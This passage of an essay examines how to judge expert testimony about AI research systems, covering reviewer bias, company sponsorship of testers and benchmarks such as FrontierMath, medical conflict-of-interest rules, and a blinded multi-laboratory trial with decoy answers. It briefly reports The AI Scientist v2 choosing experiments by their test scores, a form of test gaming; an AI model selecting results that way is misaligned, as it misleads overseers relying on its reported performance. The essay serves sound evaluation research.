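In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) studied nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's earlier work. To isolate the effect of closeness, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li measured an application's quality by the publications and citations the proposed research later produced. This was possible even for rejected applications, because applicants had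 often done enough of the work to publish it anyway.

Close reviewers favoured applications in their own area, but they were also better at telling good ones from bad. Their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, so a rule excluding them could lower the quality of the research the NIH funds.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 researchers, hid the applicants' names, and collected 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues argue that self-interest doesn't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is that experts see more of the problems in a proposal from their own area.

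Differences between the two settings may explain the opposite results. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, discussed the applications as a committee and could steer money towards their own field. The reviewers in the experiment scored anonymous proposals alone. Nguyen and Africa were more like the experiment's reviewers, since they had no colleague to help and knew where such projects go wrong. The Imperial researchers were more like the NIH reviewers, because Co-Scientist's success also drew attention to their own discovery. Neither study covers the hardest case, in which a reviewer has already written a rival answer to the same question.

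### When several outsiders beat one insider

A simple model shows how bias and knowledge trade off. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality plus a constant bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ. If *n* judges share the same bias but make independent random errors, the expected squared error of their average score is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding judges reduces the random part but leaves the bias untouched. The figures below are invented, in points on a six-point scale:

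| Judges | Bias | Random error of each judge | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source author | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| One outsider | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Two outsiders | 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Three outsiders | 0 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| One outsider briefed by the author | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Two outsiders briefed by the author | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

With these figures, a source author is a much better judge than one outsider and about as good as two. The best arrangement is for the author to brief outsiders, who then score the output. The briefing passes on some of the author's bias, so the rows for briefed outsiders have a nonzero bias.

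Independent judges' assessments are often very noisy, even in mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used proofs from the second round of First Proof to test AI graders. After the researchers dropped one error-prone system, about 30 proofs remained, and they kept only the fewer than 20 on which the human referees agreed. Independent judges can also share a blind spot, such as not knowing that a signal is a dead end, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not correct it.

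### Medical rules on judging one's own studies

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, lets scientists review literature they have contributed to. They must declare their own studies, and other members of the team decide whether those studies qualify, extract the data and assess the risk of bias. The scientists stay on the team and can explain what happened in their trials.

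The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for medical guidelines allow people with conflicts of interest to join a panel if it needs them, but only as a minority and not as chair. *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2010) describes a stricter plan by the American College of Chest Physicians, which treats intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. A methodologist without important conflicts leads each chapter, and experts with such conflicts can help gather and interpret the evidence but not decide on the recommendation.

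The limit on numbers transfers poorly to AI tests, because a group of one or two graders can't have a minority. Cochrane's rule works well for these tests because it depends on the task and the study. Under that rule, a scientist can grade AI outputs on any question except the one they have answered themselves.

The rule would also help with simpler checks. *CrossTrace* reports that its author inspected 678 reasoning steps that a model had extracted from papers for the author's own dataset, and found none fabricated. That may well be right, but the author warns that it is one person's assessment. A second person could have checked a sample of the steps in an afternoon.

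### Are intellectual interests conflicts?

Bero and Grundy would object that the chest physicians' plan treats convictions as conflicts. The shadow evaluations involve both, and Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about runaway AI are a conviction. If such doubts disqualified people from evaluating AI, optimism should too, and few informed people would be left. Bero and Grundy's objection is persuasive here. Disclosure, published forecasts and a colleague who expects the opposite result are better remedies than exclusion.

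Nguyen's position is different because he co-wrote the paper that the agent was trying to match. His authorship is on record, so nobody has to examine his beliefs to establish it. It also applies to only one question, so he could still grade a shadow evaluation of somebody else's paper. A rule limited to authorship of the answer therefore avoids most of what Bero and Grundy fear, whether or not one calls the interest a conflict. The rule does not cover financial ties, which can affect a person's judgement of every output from a company.

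The rule also has little downside, because a panel that lets an expert explain everything but not vote keeps the expert's knowledge and loses only one vote.

### Dividing the work

Scientists whose work an AI output builds on should supply facts and explanations, and other people should score it. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate published research, already uses a similar division. One of each paper's authors helps write a detailed list of requirements and clears up ambiguities, and a separate language model judges whether each requirement has been met. This works for replication because the expected result is already known. Open-ended questions need broader criteria, because otherwise the list will only describe the authors' own approach.

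First Proof divides the work similarly for new questions. Mathematicians supply the problems and answers, and specialist referees grade the submissions. The people who report the results can still have a stake in them. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that covers First Proof, discloses that nine of its authors were developers or lead investigators of one of the four systems tested in the second round.

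In a shadow evaluation, Nguyen would turn his review into notes for two or three specialists who had not worked on the alarm question. He would tell them that the agent's signals had failed in his own experiments, and attach the results. He would also name the earlier papers that the agent's recommended alarm resembles, and the specialists would read those papers and decide for themselves. He would leave out his "strong reject" and words like "bizarre", which Africa used to describe the personality agent's experiments, because such words give a verdict but no facts.

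The specialists should score the paper before and after reading the notes. If a score falls from 3 to 1 because the notes show that a method was already published, the author's knowledge has improved the judgment. If the specialist cannot say which fact lowered the score, they may just be deferring to the author. Authors can also give a score, as long as readers see it separately. A consistent gap between authors' and specialists' scores over many papers would start to show how biased authors are, although some of the gap would reflect knowledge missing from the notes.

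To separate bias from knowledge, researchers could add papers by human teams that had worked on the same questions, with the names removed. Let *A* be the mean score from source authors and *S* the mean score from briefed specialists. Then

$$\text{extra bias against AI} = (S_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{AI}}) - (S_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{human}})$$

If authors are equally stricter with everyone, the gap between their scores and the specialists' is the same for AI and human papers, so the difference between the two gaps is zero. Suppose specialists give the AI papers 3.0 and the human papers 4.0, while the authors give them 2.0 and 3.6. The authors are then 0.4 points stricter in general and another 0.6 points stricter with AI. The comparison assumes that the authors' extra knowledge exposes as many faults in human papers as in AI ones, so the papers should be of similar quality. A preference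 for their own approach would lower their scores for both kinds of paper and mostly cancel out.

Paying human teams to spend months on a question would be expensive. But several groups often work on a popular question at once, and a rival group's manuscript could serve as the human paper if that group agrees.

Finding specialists is likely to be the main difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues say they were limited to two papers because they needed experts who could spend days on each review, and this arrangement would require three or four people per paper. When no suitable specialist is available, a source author's score is still useful, and Li's results suggest it may be better than an uninformed outsider's. Readers should then give more weight to the faults and strengths they can check than to the score.

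## Payment, early access and shared authorship

Specialists who have never worked on a question may still have ties to the company whose system they are grading. The company may pay them, give them the system before rival researchers get it, write papers with them, publicise their work or control what they publish.

If an expert's fee is the same whatever they conclude, the pressure comes mainly from the hope of being hired again. Early access creates a similar pressure, and may be worth more than a fee to a scientist in a competitive field. A joint paper gives the expert a stake in the system's success, because a prominent journal is more likely to publish an impressive result. Control over publication can distort the record even if every expert is honest, because it determines which reports the public sees.

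### Co-Scientist's testers

Google offered scientists in its Trusted Tester Program early access to Co-Scientist. Penadés, Costa and Peltz, who ran the bacterial and liver tests, also became co-authors of the *Nature* paper about the system. Alphabet employs 43 of the paper's 51 authors. According to the paper's list of contributions, the three scientists helped design the study and acquire, analyse and interpret the data. They are not among the 17 people, 14 of them Alphabet employees, credited with drafting and revising the text.

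In the paper's declaration of competing interests, Gottweis and colleagues state that Alphabet funded the study and that its employees may own stock. They also name two employees of a biotechnology company, but list nothing for Penadés, Costa or Peltz. This is probably correct by the usual standards, which focus on money. But to judge how independent the three were, a reader also needs to know about their early access and shared authorship. The authorship is easy to overlook. For example, the leading scientists in the validations are authors of the paper, but Gottweis and colleagues refer to them in the third person when they write that "the scientists and experts featured in our validations" found that Co-Scientist saved them days or weeks of work.

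The scientists also received publicity. A Google DeepMind essay on science policy opens with Penadés's test, and *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) presents other users on Google's blog. Publicity helps a laboratory attract students and funding. It also makes it harder to change one's mind, because a scientist famous for being matched by an AI would find it awkward to announce that the prompt had given the answer away. Penadés does not seem to have felt much of this pressure, since he openly described Co-Scientist's failures in an interview.

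The selection of which scientists the public hears from is a bigger concern than pressure on any one of them. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that researchers from more than 100 institutions helped develop and test the system, but the public has heard in detail from only a few. With that many testers, even a bad system would earn a few favourable reports by luck. The laboratory results make it unlikely that Co-Scientist is that bad. The other testers may have been just as pleased as those who spoke publicly, but only Google can say how many were.

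### Control over publication

Under Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* (2025), customers who wanted to publish work based on Co-Scientist needed Google's prior written agreement, though an email was enough. They also had to cite Google's own paper on the system. The need for agreement allowed Google to block unflattering publications, although its purpose may have been only to prevent false claims of endorsement, which the next clause of the terms covers.

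Google Cloud has since dropped both requirements. It generally bans showing a preview product's outputs to third parties, but it has also exempted Co-Scientist from that ban when customers use it on the company's agent platform. The Imperial test predates both versions of the terms, so the team may have worked under different ones.

The Imperial paper may also have gone through an approval process. Google's web page for the *Cell* article by Gottweis and colleagues still carries an internal note describing the text as "a re-submission of a previously approved ITP". According to the note, the earlier approval covered only an enquiry to a journal, and the preprint needed a new one. The note doesn't explain what an ITP is or who approved it. This was most likely a routine company review of employees' papers, and nothing in the note suggests that anyone changed the findings. But an outside scientist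 who writes a paper with company employees may have to wait for the company's permission, even without having signed anything that restricts publication.

Readers usually learn about a test from its report, so they don't find out about tests whose reports the company vetoed. To judge a favourable report, they therefore need to know whether the company could veto publication, even if it never did, and how many other testers were subject to the same veto. A veto does not weaken a favourable report if readers already know that the test is taking place, because they can treat silence as a bad sign.

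### OpenAI's case studies

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects short case studies from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. Seven of its 14 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of those seven also list a university. The other seven work at universities or research institutes.

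Bubeck and colleagues accurately describe the studies as "guiding examples of fruitful collaboration with AI". The studies were selected, so they show what GPT-5 could do with an expert's help, but not how often it helped. The paper includes four new mathematical results, which the human authors checked themselves. Shared authorship is not much of a problem for these results, since other mathematicians can check the proofs. It matters more for claims about how much GPT-5 contributed or how much time it saved, because outsiders cannot check those without the full record of the work.

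Shared authorship can also remain relevant after a paper is published. Timothy Gowers, one of the co-authors, said six months later that he would have accepted an OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Gowers is one of the people most qualified to make that judgement, and a past joint paper is a weak reason to doubt it. Still, news stories that quote such praise could briefly mention the connection.

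### The FrontierMath dispute

Ties to an AI company can affect a benchmark as well as a testimonial. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI said its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

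According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI was free to test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them were never told. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

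OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One commenter on the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted this in writing, because breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk. But even a company that kept such a promise could gain an advantage by trying several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the score of the best one, much as The AI Scientist v2 chose experiments by their test scores. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told readers he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" without its own test.

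Epoch AI made two main changes. It promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start, and it set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that does much better on the other 250 than on these 50 has probably benefited from OpenAI's access. The comparison can detect only a large advantage, however. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

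$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

A gap of less than about 13 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance.

In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI's 25% figure could still be accurate, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But people who read about the 25% score might have expected the same from the model they could use, so an outside test is useful even when nobody has cheated.

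### How much sponsorship matters

Nobody has measured how much ties to AI companies change experts' verdicts on AI. The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) included 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Lisa Bero, who criticizes treating intellectual interests as conflicts, co-wrote it.

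Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50% of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, so poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak rival treatment or an outcome on which its product does well. An AI company can likewise choose which rival models to include and which problems to set.

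In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Even if companies tend to sponsor trials of better drugs, that cannot explain these contradictions, because two drugs cannot each be better than the other.

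If sponsorship had the same effect on a strict AI test as Cochrane found in medical trials, the pass rate of incapable systems would rise from 5% to about 6.4%. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report would fall from 18 to between 14 and 16, depending on how much the pass rate of capable systems also rose. This loss is small, which suggests that readers should not dismiss a rigorous test just because a company paid for it. The loss is probably larger for informal AI tests, which lack the protocols, registries and regulators that limit what sponsors can do in medical trials.

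### Allegiance and its causes

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a conflict of interest closer to that of a scientist judging AI outputs built on their own work. This conflict, called researcher allegiance, is a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is superior, often held because the researcher developed it or trained in it. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results favouring the preferred therapy.

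A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. If allegiance and results both follow bell curves, about 58% of trials with above-median allegiance would also have above-median results for the preferred therapy, compared with 50% if allegiance made no difference. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation varied with whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, so people who study this bias may be subject to it too.

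The correlation doesn't prove that allegiance distorts results. Researchers may come to favour a therapy because it worked in their earlier trials, in which case good results cause allegiance. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this in *Is the Allegiance Effect an Epiphenomenon of True Efficacy Differences Between Treatments?* (2012) by looking only at trials that compared different trauma-focused therapies, which appear to work about equally well. If allegiance only reflected real differences between therapies, it should not have predicted the results of these trials, but it explained 12% of the variation. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 29 comparisons in 20 studies, and small real differences between the therapies could account for part of it. Still, the result suggests that allegiance causes some bias.

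The same objection applies to AI, probably more strongly. A scientist who tries a system and finds it useless has little reason to write a paper with its developer, whereas one who gets a striking result may be invited to. Penadés's shared authorship may be partly a consequence of the match. If so, the tie did not bias his judgement of the match, but it is a sign that readers are hearing from a tester whose test went well. A company could remove this ambiguity by agreeing on access, payment and authorship with every tester beforehand, and keeping to the agreement whatever the result.

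### What disclosure can do

Disclosure makes readers aware of a tie but does not remove it. Readers must still work out how far to adjust for it, and experiments show that people often do this badly.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they knew the estimators would be told about it. Perhaps they felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or expected the estimators to discount their advice. Estimators whose advisers were paid for accuracy guessed about $14 on average. Those whose advisers were paid for high estimates guessed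 about $17 when the incentive was secret and $18 when it was disclosed, so disclosure left them slightly worse off because they didn't discount the advice enough.

Readers can also overreact to disclosures, or hardly react at all. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 physicians summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the stated source of funding. The odds that physicians would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was industry as when it was the US National Institutes of Health, and this held for rigorous trials as well as weak ones. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, by contrast, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly gave some reviewers at a medical journal the authors' full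 disclosures, and the reviewers' ratings did not change significantly.

These experiments support more specific disclosure rather than secrecy. The physicians learned who had paid but not what the sponsor had controlled, so they could only trust the research less overall. "Alphabet funded this study" leaves a reader of the Co-Scientist paper in the same position. A statement such as "The company chose 3 of 40 test reports for publication" would be much more useful, because readers could work out how that selection affects the evidence.

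### A usable statement

A statement about expert testimony on AI should answer at least four questions. The table shows what is publicly known about the two Co-Scientist tests.

| Question | Bacterial gene transfer | Liver fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, and what did the experts receive? | Alphabet funded the *Nature* study; early access and joint papers | The same; Peltz also had US government grants |
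| Who chose the question and wrote the prompt? | Penadés and Costa's team | Peltz, who set the area and the experimental method |
| Who could delay or block publication? | Unclear; Google's internal note suggests an approval step | Unclear |
| How many trials were there? | At least three questions; number of runs unclear | One prompt and one response for the data in the paper |

Peltz's answer to the last question is a good model. He told PsyPost that the prompt and response are in the paper's supplementary files, so readers can judge how much the prompt gave away. But his wording, "for the data used in the paper", leaves open whether he had tried other prompts first. A complete answer would count every attempt, including practice runs and questions the scientist later dropped.

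A full statement can be short:

> The company gave us six months of free access and no money. We chose the questions and wrote all the prompts. The company could read our manuscript 30 days before submission but could not change or block it. We asked seven questions, ran each three times, and report all 21 outputs.

Journalists could ask for the same information before quoting an expert, and an expert who has kept records could answer in a few minutes. The company should add how many other people tested the system under the same terms and how many of them have published, since an individual tester usually can't find out.

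## A trial protocol for expert testimony about AI

Twenty laboratories could each give the same AI system one question whose answer the laboratory has found but not published, and pool the results under common rules. Each laboratory would seal its answer, and someone who does not know it would write the prompt. Judges would then be shown the true answer and three decoys (plausible wrong answers), without being told which is true, and choose the one that best fits the system's output. If the system has no insight into the questions, the judges should choose the true answer about one time in four, or 5 times out of 20.

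The decoys protect against generous grading, because a generous reading of a vague sentence helps them as much as it helps the true answer.

| Person | Task | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Source author | Supplies the question and background, seals the answer, confirms that the decoys are wrong | Does not write the prompt, run the system or vote |
| Prompt writer | Turns the puzzling observation into a prompt | Does not know the answer or the decoys |
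| Operator | Runs the registered version once per question and saves everything | Does not know the answer |
| Three judges per question | Choose the best-fitting candidate | Do not know the answer, the source of the output or each other's votes |

The system never sees the candidates, because recognising the best of four explanations is easier than thinking of one.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, came close to this design. They built 16 private tasks from unpublished laboratory experiments and asked AI agents to rank, for example, ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct. A program compared each ranking with the measurements, so the test needed no judges, though a test of proposed mechanisms still would. Twelve of the 13 combinations of model and software did significantly better than random ranking, and the exception had completed only two tasks.

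### How many matches are enough

The organisers have to set the pass mark before they see any outputs. If a useless system matches the true answer on each question with probability 0.25, independently of the other questions, its chance of at least 9 matches is

$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{20-k} \approx 0.041$$

Each term is the number of ways to pick which *k* questions match, multiplied by the probability of any one such pattern. For exactly 9 matches, that is 167,960 × 0.25⁹ × 0.75¹¹, or about 2.7%. Exactly 10 matches add 1.0%, and higher counts add 0.4% in total. Replacing 0.25 with 0.6 and 0.75 with 0.4 gives the chance that a system that is right 60% of the time will pass.

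| Matches required | Useless system passes | System right 40% of the time passes | System right 60% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.2% | 58% | 98% |
| 9 | 4.1% | 40% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 24% | 87% |
| 11 | 0.4% | 13% | 76% |

Nine is a reasonable pass mark. A system that is right 60% of the time is about 23 times as likely to pass as a useless one, so a pass raises a 20% prior that the system is the better of the two to about 85%. A fail does not show that a system is useless, since one that is right 40% of the time fails more often than it passes.

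An output counts as "right" here if the judges match it to the true answer, and some of those matches are luck. If a system finds the answer to a share *s* of the questions and the judges choose at random on the rest, the match rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. A match rate of 60% means the system found the answer to about 47% of the questions.

The organisers should publish the number of matches as well as the verdict. Exactly 9 matches are only 2.6 times as likely from a system that is right 60% of the time as from a useless one, whereas 12 matches are about 240 times as likely. A score of 9 is most likely to come from a system that is right about 45% of the time.

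A single anecdote is much weaker evidence. With one question and three decoys, a useless system succeeds 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a success cannot exceed 4, even if a capable system never fails. If a capable system is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 2.4, which raises a prior of 20% to about 38%. Nine decoys would cut the chance of a lucky success to 10%, but few questions have nine plausible wrong answers. Most real anecdotes have no decoys, so nobody knows how likely a lucky match was.

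With only two candidates per question, the trial would need more questions to distinguish skill from guessing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could pick the idea that would work better in each of 33 pairs of unpublished ideas. It was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Adding more pairs would have taken a lot of work, because researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Adding decoys to each question takes much less. In the twenty-laboratory trial, a two-candidate test with a pass mark of 14 would pass a guessing system about 6% of the time, but it would pass the system that really solves 47% of the questions only 73% of the time.

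### Writing fair decoys

These figures assume that the four candidates are equally plausible before anyone knows the result. If one decoy in each set is obviously wrong, a system with ordinary background knowledge will avoid it, and its chance of a match rises from one in four to one in three. It would then reach 9 matches 19% of the time instead of 4%. If two of the three decoys are obviously wrong, it would pass 75% of the time.

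Source authors are poorly suited to writing decoys, because every wrong answer looks silly to someone who knows the right one. It is better to ask several scientists in the field who do not know the result for their best guess at the answer. The author removes any correct guesses, and a coordinator picks three of the wrong ones at random. If most of the guesses were correct, the question is too easy to use. The laboratory's abandoned hypotheses also make good decoys, since somebody once believed them.

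The candidates should have similar lengths and levels of detail. "No effect" makes a poor decoy because it rarely appears in model output, so including it would leave only three real options. The decoys also have to be false, which can be hard to guarantee. In the Imperial College test, "cf-PICIs use one kind of tail that fits many species" would have been a good decoy, but "cf-PICIs spread by conjugation" would not, because it may also turn out to be true.

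To check the decoys, the organisers can ask other specialists to choose among the four candidates after reading the question and background but no AI output. If the decoys work, the specialists should choose the true answer about 5 times out of 20. If they choose it a third of the time, the organisers can replace the weak decoys or raise the pass mark to 11. The higher mark brings false alarms back below 4%, but a system that is right 60% of the time would pass only 76% of the time.

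Good decoys do not help if the model has memorized the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a small open-weight model pairs of rival explanations, some of them from the history of science, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with invented names, where random choice would give 50%. However, it still got the Einstein question right every time with invented names, so disguising a published question is not a safe substitute for using an unpublished one.

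Some outputs will be too vague to fit any candidate, so the judges should be able to answer "none". That answer counts as a miss, so allowing it can only make the test stricter. The judges can also rate how specific each output is. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) had a language model rate predictions from 0 to 3 on how precisely they stated the problem, method, setting and a way to test the idea, without showing it which ones had come true. If most of a system's matches in the trial came from its vaguest outputs, readers would have reason to doubt those matches.

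### How an adjudication committee works

Many clinical trials depend on judgements such as whether a patient had a stroke. An adjudication committee is a group of independent experts who make these judgements under written rules, without knowing which treatment the patient received. The process usually has five steps, all of which would work in an AI trial.

1. The committee writes its rules before any cases arrive. For an AI trial, the rules would say which hypothesis counts if the system offers several, and what to do if an output fits two candidates.
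2. Staff prepare a file on each case and remove anything that reveals the treatment. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, warn that if the person who writes the summary knows the treatment, the summary can bias a blinded committee. In an AI trial, the source author should not summarise the output for the judges.
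3. Members vote separately. The trial in *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* uses three cardiologists, who may not reveal anything about the trial even to its lead investigator. *The effect of SENATOR* describes a committee whose members never review cases from their own hospital. Judges of AI outputs should likewise not review questions from their own laboratory.
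4. The committee resolves disagreements by a fixed procedure. In *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, one of the two reviewers explains their choice in detail and the other considers the explanation. If they still disagree, a third expert decides without seeing the earlier votes.
5. The committee submits its final decisions, and only then does anyone reveal the treatments or, in an AI trial, open the sealed answers.

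Three judges are usually enough. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, consider assessors who each wrongly report an event in 10% of the patients who did not have one. If three of them make independent errors and the majority decides, the error rate falls to

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If all three always make the same errors, it stays at 10%. Group discussion can make judges more alike, especially if one senior member dominates, so separate votes are the safer default.

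In the AI trial, a single judge who misreads 10% of the outputs would lower the 60% system's chance of passing from 94% to about 88%. Three independent judges would raise it to about 93%. A useless system's chance would stay at 4% either way, because judges who can't identify the true answer can't err in its favour.

The judges should see every output. Many clinical trials save money by sending the committee only the events that local doctors suspect, and the 2017 paper shows that this usually increases bias, because nobody catches the events the doctors missed. If an AI trial's judges saw only the outputs that source authors considered successful, they would catch false successes but would never see the good answers a sceptical author had dismissed.

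### Whether committees change results

Adjudication committees rarely change the outcome of a clinical trial. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients. The ratio of odds ratios between local assessors and committees was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04), so on average they found the same treatment effects. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviewed 12 studies and found no trial whose result would have differed without its committee. In nine trials that supplied cost data, adjudication cost an average of about £2,300 for each decision a committee changed. Godolphin and colleagues point out that they wrote half of the 12 studies themselves, though the other half broadly agree.

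However, local assessors were blinded in 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials, so they could not favour a treatment. In two trials with unblinded assessors, the committee looked for events independently, and the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), which suggests that the assessors had exaggerated the benefit. In ten others, the committee saw only the events that unblinded assessors had identified, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). Neither figure is conclusive alone, but the difference among the three groups of trials was statistically significant. A likely explanation is that a committee cannot correct a bias in the selection of events it receives.

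Simulations by Godolphin and colleagues also show why blinding matters. Misclassifying 2% to 6% of patients was enough to change a trial's result when local errors favoured one treatment, but when errors were random, about 65% of the events in one large example had to be wrong. Source authors know the answer and have a stake in it, so an AI trial resembles unblinded trials, where a committee is most likely to be worthwhile.

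A strict committee can also reject real events. In *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) studied seven trials sponsored by Novartis, which employs several of the authors. The committees confirmed only 62% to 88% of the hospital stays that local doctors had attributed to heart failure. Yet in most of the trials, patients were about as likely to die after a rejected event as after a confirmed one. The committees may have rejected many of these events because the paperwork was incomplete. Judges of AI outputs could similarly reject a correct idea because it lacks a detail that the rules require.

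Committees can introduce bias of their own. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) sued to get the data from a trial that compared two drugs against blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, and published their analysis in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*. The trial's adjudication committee had overruled the hospitals on 211 of the 1,878 events that decided the result. Of these changes, 139 favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured clopidogrel. The paper puts the odds of such an imbalance at 1 in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each change were equally likely to favour either drug, the chance would be around 5 in a million. One of the paper's confidence intervals also does not contain its own estimate. These errors make the paper a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The imbalance does not prove that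 the committee was wrong, because it may have corrected errors by the hospitals.

Publishing both sets of judgements lets outsiders look for such a pattern. According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, only about half of the reports that claimed to use both local and central reviewers gave both results. An AI trial should publish the judges' votes next to the source authors' verdicts. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the judges, preferably at random from a list of qualified people.

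### When nobody can be blinded

The 2014 paper on open-label trials describes how two trials handled assessments they could not blind. One compared transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Each hospital used one policy for all its patients, so all the staff knew which it was. The researchers therefore stopped counting vomited blood alone as further bleeding and required a doctor to see active bleeding during an internal examination or surgery, which left much less room for opinion.

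The other trial compared two treatments for fluid around the lungs, and the outcome was whether a patient needed another drainage procedure. A doctor who knew which treatment the patient had received could order the procedure if an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space. Below that level, the doctor needed the agreement of a colleague who did not know the treatment, and the chief investigator, who was also blinded, settled any dispute.

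An AI trial can use both methods if every qualified judge already knows the answer. Informed judges can settle narrow questions, such as whether the output names a particular protein, and a scientist from a neighbouring field can help with the rest. Narrow questions miss some good answers, just as the transfusion trial missed bleeding in a few patients who were too ill to be examined.

### Measuring agreement between judges

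Two judges can agree often by luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two judges assess all 20 outputs, and the organisers count how often each chose the true answer:

| | Judge B chose the true answer | Judge B chose something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A chose the true answer | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Judge A chose something else | 3 | 6 | 9 |
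| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agreed on 15 of the 20 outputs, or 75%. Judge A chose the true answer 55% of the time and judge B 60%. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 51% of the outputs. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over luck that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

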